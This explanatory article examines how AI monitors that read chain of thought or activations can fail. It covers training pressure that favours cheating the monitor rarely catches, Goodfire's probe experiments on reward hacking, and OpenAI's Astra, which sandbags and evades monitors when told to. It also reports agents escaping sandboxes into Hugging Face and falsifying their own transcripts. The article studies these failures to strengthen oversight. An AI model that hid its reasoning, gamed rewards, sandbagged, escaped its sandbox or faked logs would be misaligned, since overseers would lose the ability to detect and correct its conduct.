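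Suppose honest work earns the task's one point 40% of the time and cheating earns it every time. The monitor catches 90% of the cheating, and the model loses a point each time it is caught. Honest work then earns 0.4 points on average and cheating earns 0.1, so training favours honesty. But if the model happens to find a form of cheating that the monitor catches only 10% of the time, that form earns 0.9 points on average and training will favour it. The monitor's alarms will then nearly stop, and the developer will see the same thing as if the model had learned to work honestly.

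*CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, reports experiments in which training agents against a monitor of their chain of thought could make that written reasoning less reliable. A modest amount of this training made the agents more capable and better behaved. With too much, they kept cheating at a significant rate but hid their intent in the reasoning. Because this is hard to detect, the paper says developers may have to avoid putting strong pressure on the reasoning text and accept the resulting drawbacks, which it calls a monitorability tax.

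*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk by an OpenAI researcher, points out that training can shape a model's reasoning indirectly even when developers don't train on the reasoning text itself, and that nobody is sure how much this matters. A developer who uses an alarm only at runtime can still accidentally put some pressure on the next model to avoid triggering it, for example by discarding flagged transcripts and training on the rest. Choosing the version of a model that sets off the fewest alarms has a similar effect, because it can favor versions on which the monitor works badly.

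The invoice company does neither of these things when it holds a payment, but it does need to know whether its provider trains on the same signal. A researcher quoted in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* says that evasion models learn in training is already a practical worry. *AI Safety at the Frontier* notes that neither of the probe systems deployed at Anthropic and Google DeepMind addresses such evasion, so they offer no evidence either way.

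Some researchers have treated training on internal signals as taboo for these reasons. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, an online essay, argues against a blanket ban. Training tends to take the easiest route to a reward, so a penalty has to be extremely robust if evading it is the only way for the model to do well. If the model has a good honest alternative, the penalty only has to be harder to evade than the task is to do honestly. In the example above, if honest work succeeded 95% of the time instead of 40%, it would earn 0.95 points on average, more than the 0.9 from the cheating that the monitor usually misses.

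The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, also leaves the question open. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) calls the view into a model's reasoning fragile, but says that grading each step of the reasoning might be the right approach even if it makes the reasoning less useful for monitoring.

### Goodfire's experiments with probes in training

On 5 November 2026, Goodfire published a test of training on internal signals. Booth, who saw the paper before publication, says that in the main experiment Goodfire gave models maths puzzles and a file containing the answers, and told them not to open the file. With ordinary training, the models learned to look at the answers almost every time, but they almost never did when a probe for reward hacking reduced the reward.

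Goodfire then gave the models chess problems. The model trained without the penalty looked at the answers 99% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the model trained with it. Goodfire also used a probe for sycophancy to make a model less prone to agreeing with users, and the technique made medical-image models rely less on misleading clues.

This is stronger evidence than a falling probe score, because researchers can check whether a model opens a file without looking at its activations. The models really had stopped this kind of cheating, and the chess result suggests that the change wasn't limited to the maths puzzles. But opening an answer file is unusually easy to check. If a provider penalised the signal for subtly sabotaged code, it might have no independent way to find out whether the sabotage had stopped too.

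Goodfire acknowledges that the penalty can push the pattern somewhere the probe doesn't read. Co-author Thomas Fel says that in experiments, recalibrating the probe could let it detect the pattern again, and that where this failed, more sophisticated statistical tools could recognise combinations of signals that simpler probes missed. In an earlier Goodfire project, *Features as Rewards*, a probe used to reward fewer made-up claims still worked as a monitor afterwards.

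Recalibration is a good safeguard if the new probe is used only to monitor the model. It is riskier if the developer also uses the new probe in training and repeats the process, because each round favours whatever the latest probe misses. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* singles out regular retraining of the tool as the more worrying approach. A developer could keep at least one monitor out of training, so that its readings have not directly shaped the model.

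Goodfire tested models only about 1/300th the size of the leading ones. It expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly, which would help, but larger models may also find more ways to do well without setting off a probe. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result. Booth's article appeared in TIME and discloses that TIME's co-owner runs Salesforce, an investor in Goodfire.

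### GPT-6 Astra writes less down

A signal can also weaken unintentionally. OpenAI had earlier found most leading reasoning models "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so", and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that longer reasoning made them easier to monitor. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in Astra's monitorability compared with previous models, according to the system card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models but that this wasn't intentional.

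*Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI as saying it measured how much incriminating information the chain of thought contains when the model misbehaves. Astra's contains less than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is also much better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, scoring 60.9% on OpenAI's measure compared with 16.1% for Sol, according to Forkast. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks.

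OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign of reasoning concealed in unrelated text, and it considers Astra better behaved than Sol overall. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol did. Astra may have misbehaved half as much, but if the monitor that raised the flags relies partly on the chain of thought, some of the drop could come from Astra revealing less of its misbehaviour there.

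Changes in model design could take this further. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass text through the same layers repeatedly before the model writes anything. The experts it interviewed worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until a model's reasoning steps were completely opaque.

Activations would matter more in such a model because more of the work would take place in them. They might also be harder to read. Researchers developed the J-lens and most of the probes described so far on models in which each token passes through the layers once. With several passes, anyone using a probe that reads one layer would also have to choose which pass to read.

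### Other ways monitoring may degrade

Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute find that oversight currently depends on features of AI systems that nobody has guaranteed, such as models reasoning in readable text. They identify more than twenty ways these features could disappear. Each is uncertain, but together they make it likely that oversight will get worse unless developers act.

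Two of the possible changes would affect the invoice company. Agents now mostly store their memories as text. If they stored them as lists of numbers instead, the company could save a perfect copy of every email and reply and still be unable to rerun the agent's decision. Future models might also continue to learn between tasks. The model under every probe would then change slightly each day, and the company would have to keep checking its thresholds.

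Models that recognise tests and behave differently, as Claude did in the blackmail test, already threaten some audits, according to Taylor and colleagues.

The experts interviewed for the report disagreed about how likely some of this is, including whether models that reason without text will become standard. Jordan Taylor personally thinks oversight is fairly decent at present. The report recommends that developers measure and publish changes in how well people can oversee their models, avoid designs that make oversight harder, and invest in newer methods as a fallback. Reading activations is one of those methods, so it matters a great deal whether it will keep working.

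### Testing somebody else's monitor

Outsiders investigating an AI incident may have little to work with. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environments and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Henry (2026) points out in the blog post *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board, but couldn't query the main model involved.

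This was a problem because the agents had studied how to falsify their own transcripts. METR found successful small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and couldn't rule out that it had missed better attempts. Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's 91-page report. It is unclear how much reading activations would have helped, since the tools for doing so in long agent tasks are still immature. OpenAI says its monitor of written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it wasn't running, so the incident wasn't a failure of text monitoring either.

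A customer who sees only verdicts can still do part of the testing. The company could send its agent staged invoice attacks, with payments disabled, and count the alarms. The arithmetic is the same as for setting a threshold. Catching 29 attacks in a row is decent evidence of a detection rate of at least 90% on attacks of that kind. If the company wants to allow one miss, it needs 46 attacks. It would also need to test genuine invoices to check the false-alarm rate, and to decide on the number of tests before starting.

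These tests can't establish why the monitor works or whether it will continue to. An independent tester would need more from the provider:

- The exact versions of the model and the probe, with a score for every case, including the ones that raised no alarm.
- Permission to use test cases the provider hasn't seen, including honest requests that resemble attacks.
- A threshold and an alarm unit that the provider fixes beforehand.
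- The transcripts, so that the tester can find out whether a monitor that reads only text would do as well.
- An account of whether the provider used the probe, or its alarms, to train or select the model.
- Continued access to the model after an incident, and a new test after each update.

The training history is the hardest to check from outside, because a model that has learned to avoid setting off a probe triggers as few alarms as a safe one. To tell them apart, the tester would need tasks in which misconduct leaves evidence independent of the probe, as opening the answer file did in Goodfire's experiment.

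Redwood Research has proposed that outside evaluators verify how much reasoning companies' most advanced models can do without writing anything readable, including models that exist only as internal prototypes. The evaluators could interview employees without having to see the designs, and employees would have a way to tell them if the company's account was false. The same interviews might also cover other facts that a provider won't show directly, such as whether anyone had trained a model against its own monitor. The provider and its tester would have to write their own standard for the rest of the test, because NIST's report, as Gauci summarises it, found no validated method or agreed measure for monitoring AI systems in live use.
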